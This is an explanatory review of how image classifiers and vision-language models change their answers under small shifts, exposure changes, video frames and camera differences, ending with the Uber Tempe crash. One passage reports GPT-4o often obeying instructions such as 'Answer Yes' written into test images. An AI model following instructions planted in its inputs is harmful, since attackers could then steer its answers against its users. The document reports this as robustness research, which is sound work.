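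A larger crop would weaken the guarantee. ImageNet classifiers normally shrink a photograph to 256 pixels and use the central 224. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if their method chooses the 224-pixel crop instead, but their formula then gives a bound of only (31/35)², or 78%. With the 140-pixel crop, the bound falls to 75% for shifts of up to three pixels and 42% for shifts of up to nine.

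A cyclic version of the method lets crops wrap around the image edges. Every shifted copy then contains the same set of crops, so the output never changes under a whole-pixel cyclic shift. With this version, DINOv2 reached 100% consistency and 83.9% accuracy, almost the same accuracy as without the method.

The 91% is an average over pictures, so it is a poor guide to how a camera fixed in front of one scene will perform. If the two best crops in that scene have similar scores and one is near the edge, vibration could make the selection switch between them repeatedly. The theorem's assumption is also hard to verify for real photographs, particularly with the blob filter, which is designed to favour some parts of a picture. Discarding most of the image is acceptable for naming one large object, but it could cause a car to miss a pedestrian at the side of the road.

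The method also handles only whole-pixel shifts. If the camera turns enough to shift the image by half a pixel, the values inside every crop change slightly, and so do the scores. The method may then pick a completely different crop, because the random score is computed by taking a remainder, which can turn a tiny change into a large one. Shifman and Weiss suggest enlarging the picture before choosing the crop so that fractional shifts become whole ones, but leave this for future work.

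## Experiments that edit still images

The simplest way to test a network's sensitivity is to edit a stored picture slightly and run the network on both versions. If the network always gives the same output for the same image, any change in the output must come from the edit. The method also takes little effort, which is why much of the evidence on small camera changes comes from experiments of this kind.

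### One-pixel edits to photographs

Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made pairs of almost identical pictures in four ways:

1. Cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it to 224 pixels, and repeat with the square one pixel away diagonally.
2. Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it somewhere in a black frame 224 pixels wide, then move it by one pixel.
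3. Do the same, but fill the frame with colours blended from the edge of the photograph.
4. Place the shrunken photograph in a black frame and enlarge it by one pixel instead of moving it.

A person cannot see the difference between the two pictures in any of these pairs. The table shows how often the networks changed their label for cropped pictures and for pictures moved within a black frame. Keras and PyTorch are software packages that supply pretrained networks.

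| Network | Label changed, cropped | Label changed, black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

The well-known figure of 30% applies to pictures that were shrunk and placed in a frame. Cropping, which is closer to what a turning camera does, changed far fewer labels. Two networks of the same design can also differ a lot. On cropped pictures, the Keras version of ResNet50 changed its label more than twice as often as the PyTorch version.

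The black frame causes more flips mainly because it makes objects smaller than those in the training pictures. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the framed photograph to about 220 pixels, the flip rate fell to around 10%. They also trained a network on shrunken, framed copies of CIFAR-10 images, which helped mostly at the sizes used in training. Object size still matters for a camera on a car, where a distant pedestrian fills a small part of the picture, although the background is not black.

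Newer models also do better with familiar material. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of rotated photographs as the same picture but only 70% of rotated handwritten characters. All the rotations were 10 degrees or more.

### Labels are steadier than embeddings

Shifman and Weiss repeated the cropping experiment with larger and newer networks, moving a window around inside each photograph as they did with the golf ball. They found that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the network's representation of about 40% of images.

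A network failed on a photograph if any one-pixel shift changed which of 1,300 other pictures the photograph's embedding matched most closely. DINOv2 failed on 38% of photographs and OpenCLIP on 43%. These are worst-case rates, and they measure changes in the embedding, not the label.

| Network | Same label after a random one-pixel shift | Same label after every one-pixel shift | Same match after a random one-pixel shift | Same match after every one-pixel shift |
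|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

DINOv2 keeps its label on 97.6% of one-pixel shifts, and 93.5% of its labels stay the same under all of them. "About 40%" and "2.4%" are therefore both correct descriptions of how often the same shift affects this network. The 2.4% figure counts label changes, so an engineer who needs only the name of the object can use it.

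The embedding results matter for programs that use the embedding directly, for example to recognise a particular place or person. But the matching test is so strict that a changed match doesn't show that the embedding moved far. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change in the embedding can change which one matches.

ResNet50's flip rate of 5.5% is close to the 6% that Azulay and Weiss measured for the PyTorch version on cropped pictures. Labels from DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L flip less than half as often, so label stability has improved.

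Larger shifts mostly reduce worst-case stability. When Shifman and Weiss allowed shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2's label still stayed the same for 95.9% of random shifts, but only 84.2% of its labels stayed the same under every shift. For the 1,000-pixel camera described earlier, a nine-pixel shift in a 256-pixel picture corresponds to a turn of about two degrees.

### Questions about slightly altered pictures

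Vision-language models have a harder task than naming one object, because they must connect a question to the right part of the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested several of them on NaturalBench, which has 7,600 simple questions about photographs, mostly with two possible answers. In these tests, described earlier, each picture had 27 altered versions, and the flips were heavily concentrated in certain pictures.

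The researchers also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 of the pictures. Each cell below gives the share of variants that changed the model's answer, then the share of pictures for which at least one variant did.

| Edit | Variants | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 8 | 6% / 17% | 8% / 19% | 7% / 17% |
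| Border of 4 to 16 pixels added or trimmed | 8 | 7% / 17% | 8% / 18% | 7% / 17% |
| Shrunk to 90% | 1 | 8% / 8% | 8% / 8% | 6% / 6% |
| Shrunk to 90% and framed | 2 | 8% / 9% | 8% / 11% | 8% / 10% |
| Rotated by 30° either way | 2 | 8% / 17% | 8% / 15% | 8% / 16% |
| Text written across the picture | 6 | 9% / 25% | 34% / 92% | 12% / 41% |
| All edits | 27 | 7% / 36% | 14% / 93% | 8% / 49% |

GPT-4o's high total comes almost entirely from the text edits, which include instructions such as "Answer 'Yes'". Following instructions written in an image is a serious security problem, but small camera movements would not trigger it. The three models have very similar results for shifts.

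How often a shift changes the answer depends heavily on the type of question. On SEED-Bench, another collection of questions about pictures, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of pictures when the question involved counting objects or reading text, compared with 14% when it was about the scene as a whole. Counting and reading depend on small details, which a shift is more likely to disturb. Some of the changed answers to counting questions may be reasonable, though, because a cyclic shift can split an object at the edge of the picture and put the pieces on opposite sides.

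Wani and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with very similar edits to about 14,000 SEED-Bench pictures. Shifts changed 6.2% of answers, and at least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of pictures. These results are almost the same as those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench.

The flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out in the accuracy score. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that find the right place to click on a computer screen. Changing the screen's visual style made 378 of 4,680 predictions worse and 320 better, and the net change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

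Flips can also go mostly in one direction. When Wani and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL models whether a particular object was in a picture, rotating or shrinking the picture mostly made the models miss objects they had found before. For a system that detects pedestrians, missing one is more dangerous than reporting one who isn't there.

### Changes inside the model

A model's answer can stay the same while its internal state changes. Wani and colleagues measured this change as a percentage of the typical distance between the model's internal states for two unrelated pictures. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a shift moved the internal state by 4% of that distance, and a 30-degree rotation moved it by 9%. Text that told the model to choose a different answer moved it by 78% on average, often without changing the answer.

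The evidence for this "hidden instability" is much stronger for text than for camera-like edits. Drift of 4% is small, and some drift is unavoidable because the input has changed. The text result also varies between models. The same measure gives only about 18% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google.

It is also unclear whether the amount of drift predicts which answers will flip. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that edits that changed an answer moved the model's internal state further, on average, than edits that did not. Jung and colleagues found that the two kinds of edits moved it almost equally far (15.2 for edits that changed the answer, 15.6 for those that did not), but in different directions. An alarm that goes off when the internal state moves too far might therefore miss many flips.

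### Slight changes in exposure

Jung and colleagues published the most relevant test of recent commercial models in September 2026. They took physics questions from M3CoT, a collection of questions about pictures that require several steps of reasoning, and made 15 copies of each picture with slightly different exposure. They counted the questions where at least one copy changed the model's answer.

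| Model | Accuracy on the original pictures | Questions with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Each edit changed the exposure by 0.45 to 0.65 EV. One EV is a doubling or halving of the light, so the brighter copies had 37% to 57% more light and the darker ones 27% to 36% less. A person would still see the same picture, but these changes are larger than the word "slight" may imply.

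Jung and colleagues also tested the two open models on other edits, including some that resemble common camera faults. These figures come from a separate set of questions and again show how many had at least one flip.

| Pictures | Edit | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions | Exposure | 43% | 62% |
| Physics questions | Colour balance | 44% | 61% |
| Robot scenes | Exposure | 19% | 26% |
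| Robot scenes | Smudged lens | 15% | 27% |
| Robot scenes | Blur from camera shake | 17% | 33% |
| Medical images | Rotation of 1.5° to 4° | 57% | 63% |

Of these, the robot scenes are closest to the machines that engineers worry about, and they produced the fewest flips. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text about two copies of a robot scene until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. It then predicted different actions for the robot. Flips typically begin this way. When the text for two copies first diverged, the model had usually been almost undecided between two words.

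Wani and colleagues found a much smaller effect of brightness than Jung and colleagues did. On 100 pictures from a different collection, changing brightness and contrast altered no more than 1.8% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, while blurring altered 8.0% and moderate file compression 7.4%. Part of the difference between the studies comes from their measures, because Wani and colleagues counted each edit separately, while Jung and colleagues counted a question if its answer flipped in any of 15 attempts. The tasks probably explain much of the rest, since a physics problem with several written steps gives a small disturbance more chances to change the answer.

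### Did exposure cause the flips?

The two open models' outputs were exactly repeatable, so any flips in their answers came from the edits to the pictures. Jung and colleagues report no repeated runs on the unchanged pictures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so we can't tell how many of those models' flips would have happened without the edits.

Other tests show that models can change their answers between runs under the same conditions, so the missing control could matter a great deal. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers between two such runs, compared with 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 16.3% of 43 video clips inconsistently across three runs,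 even at temperature zero.

These tasks are very different from physics questions, so the rates don't carry over. GPT-5.5 must be steadier on the physics questions, since only 9.6% of its answers changed even once in 15 attempts. But a little randomness adds up over that many attempts. If a model randomly and independently changed 1.5% of its answers on each run, about 20% of questions would show at least one change in 15 runs, which is close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Random changes probably cluster on hard questions, which would reduce this number, but chance could still account for a large part of the result.

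GPT-5.5 flipped on 41 questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped on 31 of them, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This overlap suggests that some questions are unstable for many models, but it doesn't show that exposure causes the flips, because hard questions would also produce more random changes.

Running each unchanged picture 15 more times would show how much each model's answers vary by chance. Until someone does this, the figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are best read as rough upper limits on the effect of these exposure changes. The gap between the two models may partly exist because one model's answers are more random than the other's.

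### Tests of newer models

*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) covers several newer models, but with stronger edits. Each model had to transcribe 170 diagrams exactly, before and after heavy JPEG compression. The table shows the results at a JPEG quality of 30 out of 100.

| Model | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 2 |
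| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 7 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost more diagrams than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a newer version of a model is not necessarily steadier. Most of the changes in Gemma 4's results are also not reflected in its accuracy, since 16 results changed but the score fell by only two. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better at a quality of 10, losing nine diagrams and gaining two, even though the compression is much heavier. Chance may therefore explain some of these differences too.

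Heavy compression is a poor substitute for a small camera movement. The exposure results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 remain the more useful evidence about cameras, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### Steering a model back to its first answer

Jung and colleagues also propose a way to reduce flips without retraining the model. They collect pairs of pictures where a small edit changed the answer, record how the model's activations differ within each pair, and extract the eight most important directions of change. When the model answers a new question, their program measures the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next words. If the gap falls below 0.3, the program weakens the activations along the eight directions until the gap rises above 0.7.

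On the physics questions with altered exposure, steering restored 64.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers but also changed 12.1% of the answers that had not flipped. At these rates, steering restores more answers than it disturbs only if at least 16% of edited copies would otherwise flip. Steering worked less well on Gemma-3-12B, where it restored half of the flipped answers and changed 31% of the stable ones.

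This comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because it uses the unsteered model's answers as the reference. A machine would always run the steered model, so the relevant test is whether the steered answers agree with each other. The method also needs separate calibration for each model and type of edit. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't have.

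### Are bigger or more accurate models steadier?

Among the four models Jung and colleagues compared, the predictions of the more accurate ones flipped less. Wani and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, using all of their edits together, and conclude that robustness does not improve as models become larger and more accurate.

| Family | Smaller model: accuracy / pictures affected | Larger model: accuracy / pictures affected |
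|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2B and 8B) | 61.7% / 37.6% | 65.7% / 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B and 7B) | 33.0% / 19.9% | 55.9% / 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) | 47.0% / 47.1% | 53.0% / 67.1% |

B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. These totals include text edits and large rotations, but the pattern also holds for shifts alone in the Gemma family, where they changed 9.7% of the smaller model's answers and 14.5% of the larger one's.

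Neither paper found a link between flips and the number of parameters, and in both papers Gemma-3-12B is less stable than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The papers disagree about accuracy, and much of that disagreement probably comes from the range of models tested. Jung and colleagues compared models whose accuracy ran from 48% to 93%. The most accurate of these can't flip often, because two sets of answers that are both 93% correct can differ on at most 14% of questions. The models that Wani and colleagues tested were all below 66%, where accuracy puts no useful limit on flips.

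A weak model can also be stable because its answers depend little on the image. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B was the most stable model in the comparison but also the least accurate, scoring 33% on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

Among the ordinary networks that Shifman and Weiss tested, the more accurate ones generally gave more stable labels. But the alias-free network, which was designed to tolerate shifts, was more stable than all of them, even though it was nine percentage points less accurate than DINOv2.

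### Are stable answers more likely to be right?

Within a single model, answers that stay the same when the picture is edited are more likely to be correct. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly overall, and 88% of those where no edit changed its answer. These stable questions made up 71% of the total, which implies an accuracy of only about 56% on the rest, not much better than chance.

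The results from Wani and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their counts imply that shifts changed about 4% of Qwen3-VL-2B's correct answers and about 10% of its wrong ones.

Stability in small models carries some information about larger ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer a question correctly, using only the stability of smaller open models on the same question. When they set the program so that 92% of the answers it approved were correct, it approved 40% of all Gemini's correct answers. When they used Gemini's own confidence instead, with the same 92% requirement, only 21% were approved.

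A machine could run the model on a few shifted copies of each picture and request a second check when the answers disagree. This would catch many errors, but it multiplies the computation and misses cases where the model gives the same wrong answer on every copy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong 12% of the time even when no edit changed its answer.

Running a model on extra edited copies of a picture may add less information if the model reports its confidence, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.76) between confidence and stability under edits. That correlation may not hold for models that reason at length, since Jung and colleagues found that a model's confidence in the original run barely predicted changes in its answer.

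### What editing a stored picture leaves out

An edited picture can imitate a small turn of the camera quite well, but not a sideways move, because the original picture doesn't contain the surfaces that the move would reveal. A sideways move would also shift near objects further than distant ones, and none of the shifts in these experiments does that.

Even a change in exposure is hard to imitate by editing. If a camera recorded a dark coat as solid black, brightening the file produces a grey patch with no detail. A longer exposure would have recorded the folds of the coat, but it would also have blurred anything moving.

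With real cameras, several things also change at once. When a car hits a pothole, its camera may turn, shift and blur the picture in the same fraction of a second, while its automatic exposure responds to a different part of the scene. The experiments mostly test one edit at a time, which is the right way to find a cause. But adding the separate flip rates won't reliably predict the edits' combined effect, because two edits may affect the same pictures, or one may make the other's effect worse.

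People took most of these photographs and framed the subject clearly, while a camera on a machine records whatever is in front of it. Azulay and Weiss found far more flips on pictures unlike the training images, so a network may be less stable on a machine than in these tests.

Some edits can make a network seem more sensitive to camera movement than it is. A cyclic shift creates a visible seam where the left and right edges of the image meet, and a black frame adds a border that does not exist in real scenes. A network that fails because of the seam or the frame might still work well when a camera turn shifts the image by the same number of pixels.

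## Recordings from video and from different cameras

Recording a small change with a real camera avoids the seams and black borders that editing can add to a picture. Researchers have done this by comparing neighbouring frames of a video and by photographing the same object with several cameras. These comparisons are less controlled, because several things usually change between two recordings and nobody has measured how far the camera moved.

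### Neighbouring frames of a video

In 2019, two teams tested image classifiers on video frames a fraction of a second apart and got very different results. The networks they tested are now old, but the reason their results differed still matters when interpreting robustness scores.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, picked 56,209 frames from YouTube clips of everyday objects. They trained 12 network designs in two ways each, then tested them on the five frames before and after each picked frame, at 15 frames a second. Their measure was the chance that a network labels the neighbour correctly, given that it labelled the picked frame correctly:

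$$R = P\big(f(x')=y \mid f(x)=y\big)$$

Here x is the picked frame, x′ the neighbour and y the correct label. The best networks lost about 3% on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, according to Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*

Gu and colleagues concluded that more accurate networks are more robust, but this is probably due in part to how they measured robustness. A network that is 89% accurate on the neighbours gets only 11% of them wrong, so it can lose at most 11/89, or 12%, of its correct answers. A network that is 73% accurate could lose up to 37%. The measure also doesn't count answers that go from wrong to right, which should be about as common, since neighbouring frames are equally hard on average. A 3% loss therefore means that the network gets one frame right and the other wrong in roughly 5% of frame pairs.

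In a stricter test, Shankar and colleagues took up to ten frames on either side of each picked frame, again covering about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers threw out pairs with wrong labels or with noticeable changes in motion, blur or background. A network scored a point for a clip only if it was right on every remaining frame.

| Task and videos | Network | Picked frame | Worst similar frame | Drop |
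|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, ImageNet videos | ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
| Naming, ImageNet videos | ResNet-152, also trained on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| Naming, YouTube | ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| Naming, YouTube | ResNet-152, also trained on video | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |
| Detection, ImageNet videos | Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |

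The last row uses a score out of 100 based on both label accuracy and box placement. When Shankar and colleagues scored the boxes alone, the drop was still 12.4 points, so the errors were in the boxes as well as the labels.

Across all their networks, they report median drops of 16 points on the ImageNet videos, 10 on the YouTube videos and 14 for detection. The 10-point figure looks too low, because the paper's full list of about 60 networks has a median drop of nearly 15 points on the YouTube videos. The median is 10 only for the five representative networks in the summary table.

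### Why one team found 3% and the other 10% or more

Most of the gap comes from averaging over frames instead of taking the worst one. Suppose a network classifies the chosen frame correctly in each of 100 clips, every clip has 20 neighbouring frames, and the network misclassifies 60 of those 2,000 neighbours. Average accuracy on the neighbours is 3 points lower than on the chosen frames. The worst-frame score drops by 3 points if all 60 errors fall in three clips, but by 60 points if each error falls in a different clip. Shankar and colleagues make the same argument with a pair of example videos.

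The choice of frames, by contrast, should have made the drop larger for Gu and colleagues. They did not have anyone check their frames, so some of their 3% may come from fast movement that really did change the picture. The other team's reviewers discarded 19% of the pairs, which reduced the drop for the video-trained ResNet-152 from 16.2 to 14.4 points on the ImageNet videos. This was still larger than the drop Gu and colleagues found, even though the remaining pairs showed milder changes, which leaves the worst-frame rule as the main explanation. The reviewers also found missing labels on 41% of the YouTube frames they kept, and these could have made some correct answers look wrong in the earlier test.

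Which number matters more depends on whether the machine pools many frames or acts on each one as it arrives.

Extra training on video made the networks much more accurate but barely changed the drop on the ImageNet videos, which went from 15.0 points to 15.1 for ResNet-50. Training on pictures with added noise or blur didn't help much either.

Gu and colleagues found some support for simple tests on edited pictures. Across their 24 trained networks, robustness to small shifts of the crop had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to neighbouring video frames, while robustness to pixelation had a correlation of −0.1. A crop-shift test therefore ranks networks in nearly the same order as a video test, though both scores also rise with accuracy, which would raise the correlation. The two tests may still give different failure rates.

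An engineer can't use video to isolate the effect of a loose camera bracket on a network's accuracy, because the object may also move, the lens may refocus and the compression may change between frames. When Shankar and colleagues left out one type of compressed frame, the drop in accuracy shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but this also left fewer clips and fewer frames from which to pick the worst.

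### The same object through different phones

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) varied the camera while keeping the scene fixed. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and displayed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. A single small network, MobileNetV2, labelled all 68,125 photographs the phones took.

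The network's accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. Cidon and colleagues call this instability. It doesn't count pictures that the network got wrong on every phone but with different labels, so the predicted label must have changed at least that often.

A single phone can produce the same effect. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, with a Samsung Galaxy S10 that nobody touched in between. The network labelled one photograph "bubble" and the other "water bottle". They attribute such changes to random noise in the sensor. One example doesn't establish a rate, but it illustrates why the unmoved-camera control described earlier is needed.

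They then looked for the causes by changing one stage of the process at a time.

| What differed | Pictures with both a right and a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone (five phones) | 14–17% | 59–64% |
| Image-processing software (two programs) | 14.1% | 50.0% and 54.8% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 9.7% | 53.9–55.2% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 7.6% | 54.0–54.5% |
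| Processor and operating system (five phones) | 0.6% | not reported |

**Image processing** turns the sensor's readings into a picture by correcting colour and removing noise. Phone makers don't give access to this step, so Cidon and colleagues ran raw files through Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick instead. The 14.1% therefore measures the effect of switching between these two programs, and the effect of switching between two real phones could be larger or smaller.

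**Compression** had almost no effect on accuracy, which was slightly higher at the lowest JPEG quality than at the highest. However, 7.6% of the pictures got a right answer at some of the three settings and a wrong answer at others.

When Cidon and colleagues gave identical files to five phones, the few differences in the answers seemed to come from how two of the phones decoded JPEG files, not from the processors. With PNG files, all five phones gave the same answers.

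No experiment isolated **the sensor and lens**, but one result suggests that they matter. When the iPhone and the Samsung saved raw files and the same program converted both, instability fell by only 11.5%. It should have fallen much further if processing and compression explained nearly all of it. However, Cidon and colleagues point out that phones may process even their "raw" files. Small differences in viewpoint may also have contributed, because the phones couldn't all occupy the same spot.

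The percentages in the table add up to far more than the total for whole phones because the same borderline pictures tend to flip whatever the cause. On most unstable pictures, the network had low confidence in both its right and its wrong answers, but on a noticeable minority it had high confidence on one phone and low confidence on the other.

### Training the network to ignore the phone

Cidon and colleagues reduced the problem by adapting an existing method called stability training. The network sees each training picture x together with an altered version x′, and the training process minimises

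$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_2$$

L<sub>0</sub> is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The second term is the distance between the network's embeddings of the two pictures, weighted by α. To keep the total penalty low, the network must label x correctly and give x′ a similar embedding.

The networks were trained on Samsung photographs and tested on photographs from both the Samsung and the iPhone. Ordinary training left 7.2% of pictures unstable. Using a matching iPhone photograph as x′ for every Samsung one reduced this to 3.9%, and using only ten iPhone photographs per kind of object reduced it to 4.2%. A version that used random changes in colour, brightness and compression instead of iPhone photographs, with a different formula for the second term, reached 4.5%. Accuracy also rose slightly.

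The paper's headline figure is a 75% reduction, which seems to be the drop from roughly 15% before any extra training to 3.9%. Compared with ordinary training on the same photographs, the reduction is 46% with the full set of iPhone photographs and 42% with ten photographs per kind of object. The 42% is still a good result for so few photographs, at least for five kinds of object on a screen.

In *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*, Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024) photographed five real cups and mugs, rather than images on a screen. They used six webcams, five distances and three backgrounds, and classified the 4,650 pictures with ResNet-18. Changing the webcam could change the top label, mostly against busy backgrounds and when the network gave "cup" and "coffee mug" similar probabilities.

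Some of these differences are fairly large. The webcams' fields of view ranged from 55 to 90 degrees, so by the pinhole model a mug would appear almost twice as wide through the narrowest as through the widest. But labels also changed between webcams with similar fields of view. Many of these label changes would be harmless in practice, since a cup and a mug are nearly the same thing.

### Real changes of light and exposure

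The largest tests with real sensors come from a group at Seoul National University and its collaborators. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a collection of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures displayed on a screen in a dark room. The team switched the room lights on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. The table gives accuracy on the test half of the collection.

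| Network | Original picture | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Automatic exposure did badly, and for the smaller networks it was worse than the average manual setting. A bright screen in a dark room is probably a hard case for it. The "best" column somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers chose that setting using the test results.

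The brightest manual setting gives about 160,000 times the exposure of the darkest, or 17 doublings, while the exposure edits in the tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were about half of one doubling. Switching the room lights on or off under automatic exposure is closer to ordinary variation, and it changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the network.

Training on edited pictures didn't carry over well to real exposures. Adding heavy digital distortions to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on a standard set of edited pictures from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on real photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training pictures with real photographs taken under varied settings raised accuracy on new photographs of this kind from 49.6% to 55.8%. An engineer who expects exposure to vary should therefore collect training pictures with the camera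 itself.

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a second collection, with 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Prints reflect the room's light, as most real objects do, while a screen emits its own. The paper also introduces a method called Lens, which photographs the scene at several camera settings and keeps the picture on which the network is most confident.

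*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, on both collections. CLIP scored 87.6% on the original pictures, but automatic exposure reduced this to 49.0% for the screen and 37.7% for the prints. Lens raised these scores to 82.5% and 61.1%. Im and colleagues reached 87.9% and 67.3% by keeping several photographs whose effect inside the network most resembled that of ordinary pictures and taking a vote. Digitally varying the colour and brightness of the automatic exposures mostly made results slightly worse, as one would expect if the camera never recorded the missing detail.

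All these figures are accuracies. The camera took five automatic exposures of every picture under each lighting condition. These would be ideal for measuring prediction flips between nearly identical photographs, but averaging over the five hides the flips. None of these tests includes GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the evidence on commercial models still comes from edited pictures.

### What changing labels did in Tempe

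The 2018 Uber crash shows how a system that acts on labels can fail when the labels keep changing. The NTSB reconstructed how the car's software classified the pedestrian as she walked across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
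| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed her label, so its prediction kept returning to "stationary". The "other" label was worse, because the software assigned such objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

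A steady label alone would not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had just stayed the same for two readings in a row, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist normally would. It needed a longer record of her sideways movement to outweigh that assumption.

This crash is evidence of how unstable labels can affect the software that receives them, whatever the cause of the instability. It was not a test of camera shifts. The system combined lidar, radar and cameras, and in the NTSB's timeline the first label came from radar and all the later ones from lidar. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no sensor faults.

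Uber later reran the recorded sensor data through new software that kept an object's history when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That result is encouraging, but the new software included many other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the kept history alone.

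### Smoothing labels over time

A tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame, can hide brief flips by combining several frames before assigning a label. The simplest way is a majority vote over the most recent frames. The table is for a label that is wrong in 10% of frames, independently, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second. The last two columns show how much the vote delays the response to a change in the correct label, and how far a car moving at 20 metres a second (45 mph) travels during that delay.

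| Frames in the vote | Wrong after voting | Added delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | None | None |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.07 seconds | 1.3 m |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.23 seconds | 4.7 m |
| 31 | Almost never | 0.5 seconds | 10 m |

Real errors aren't independent across frames, so a five-frame vote helps less than it seems to. If a network mislabels an object for a second because of the angle of the light, the vote will be wrong for most of that second. The video studies allow a rough estimate of how much voting could help. If the 3% average loss and the 8-point worst-frame drop on YouTube clips applied to the same network, an unstable clip would fail on about a third of its frames. A vote over the whole clip would correct many of those errors, but it would take over half a second.

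When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. In Tempe, the car covered nearly 19 metres during that second. Uber later removed the delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased at test speeds of up to 25 mph.

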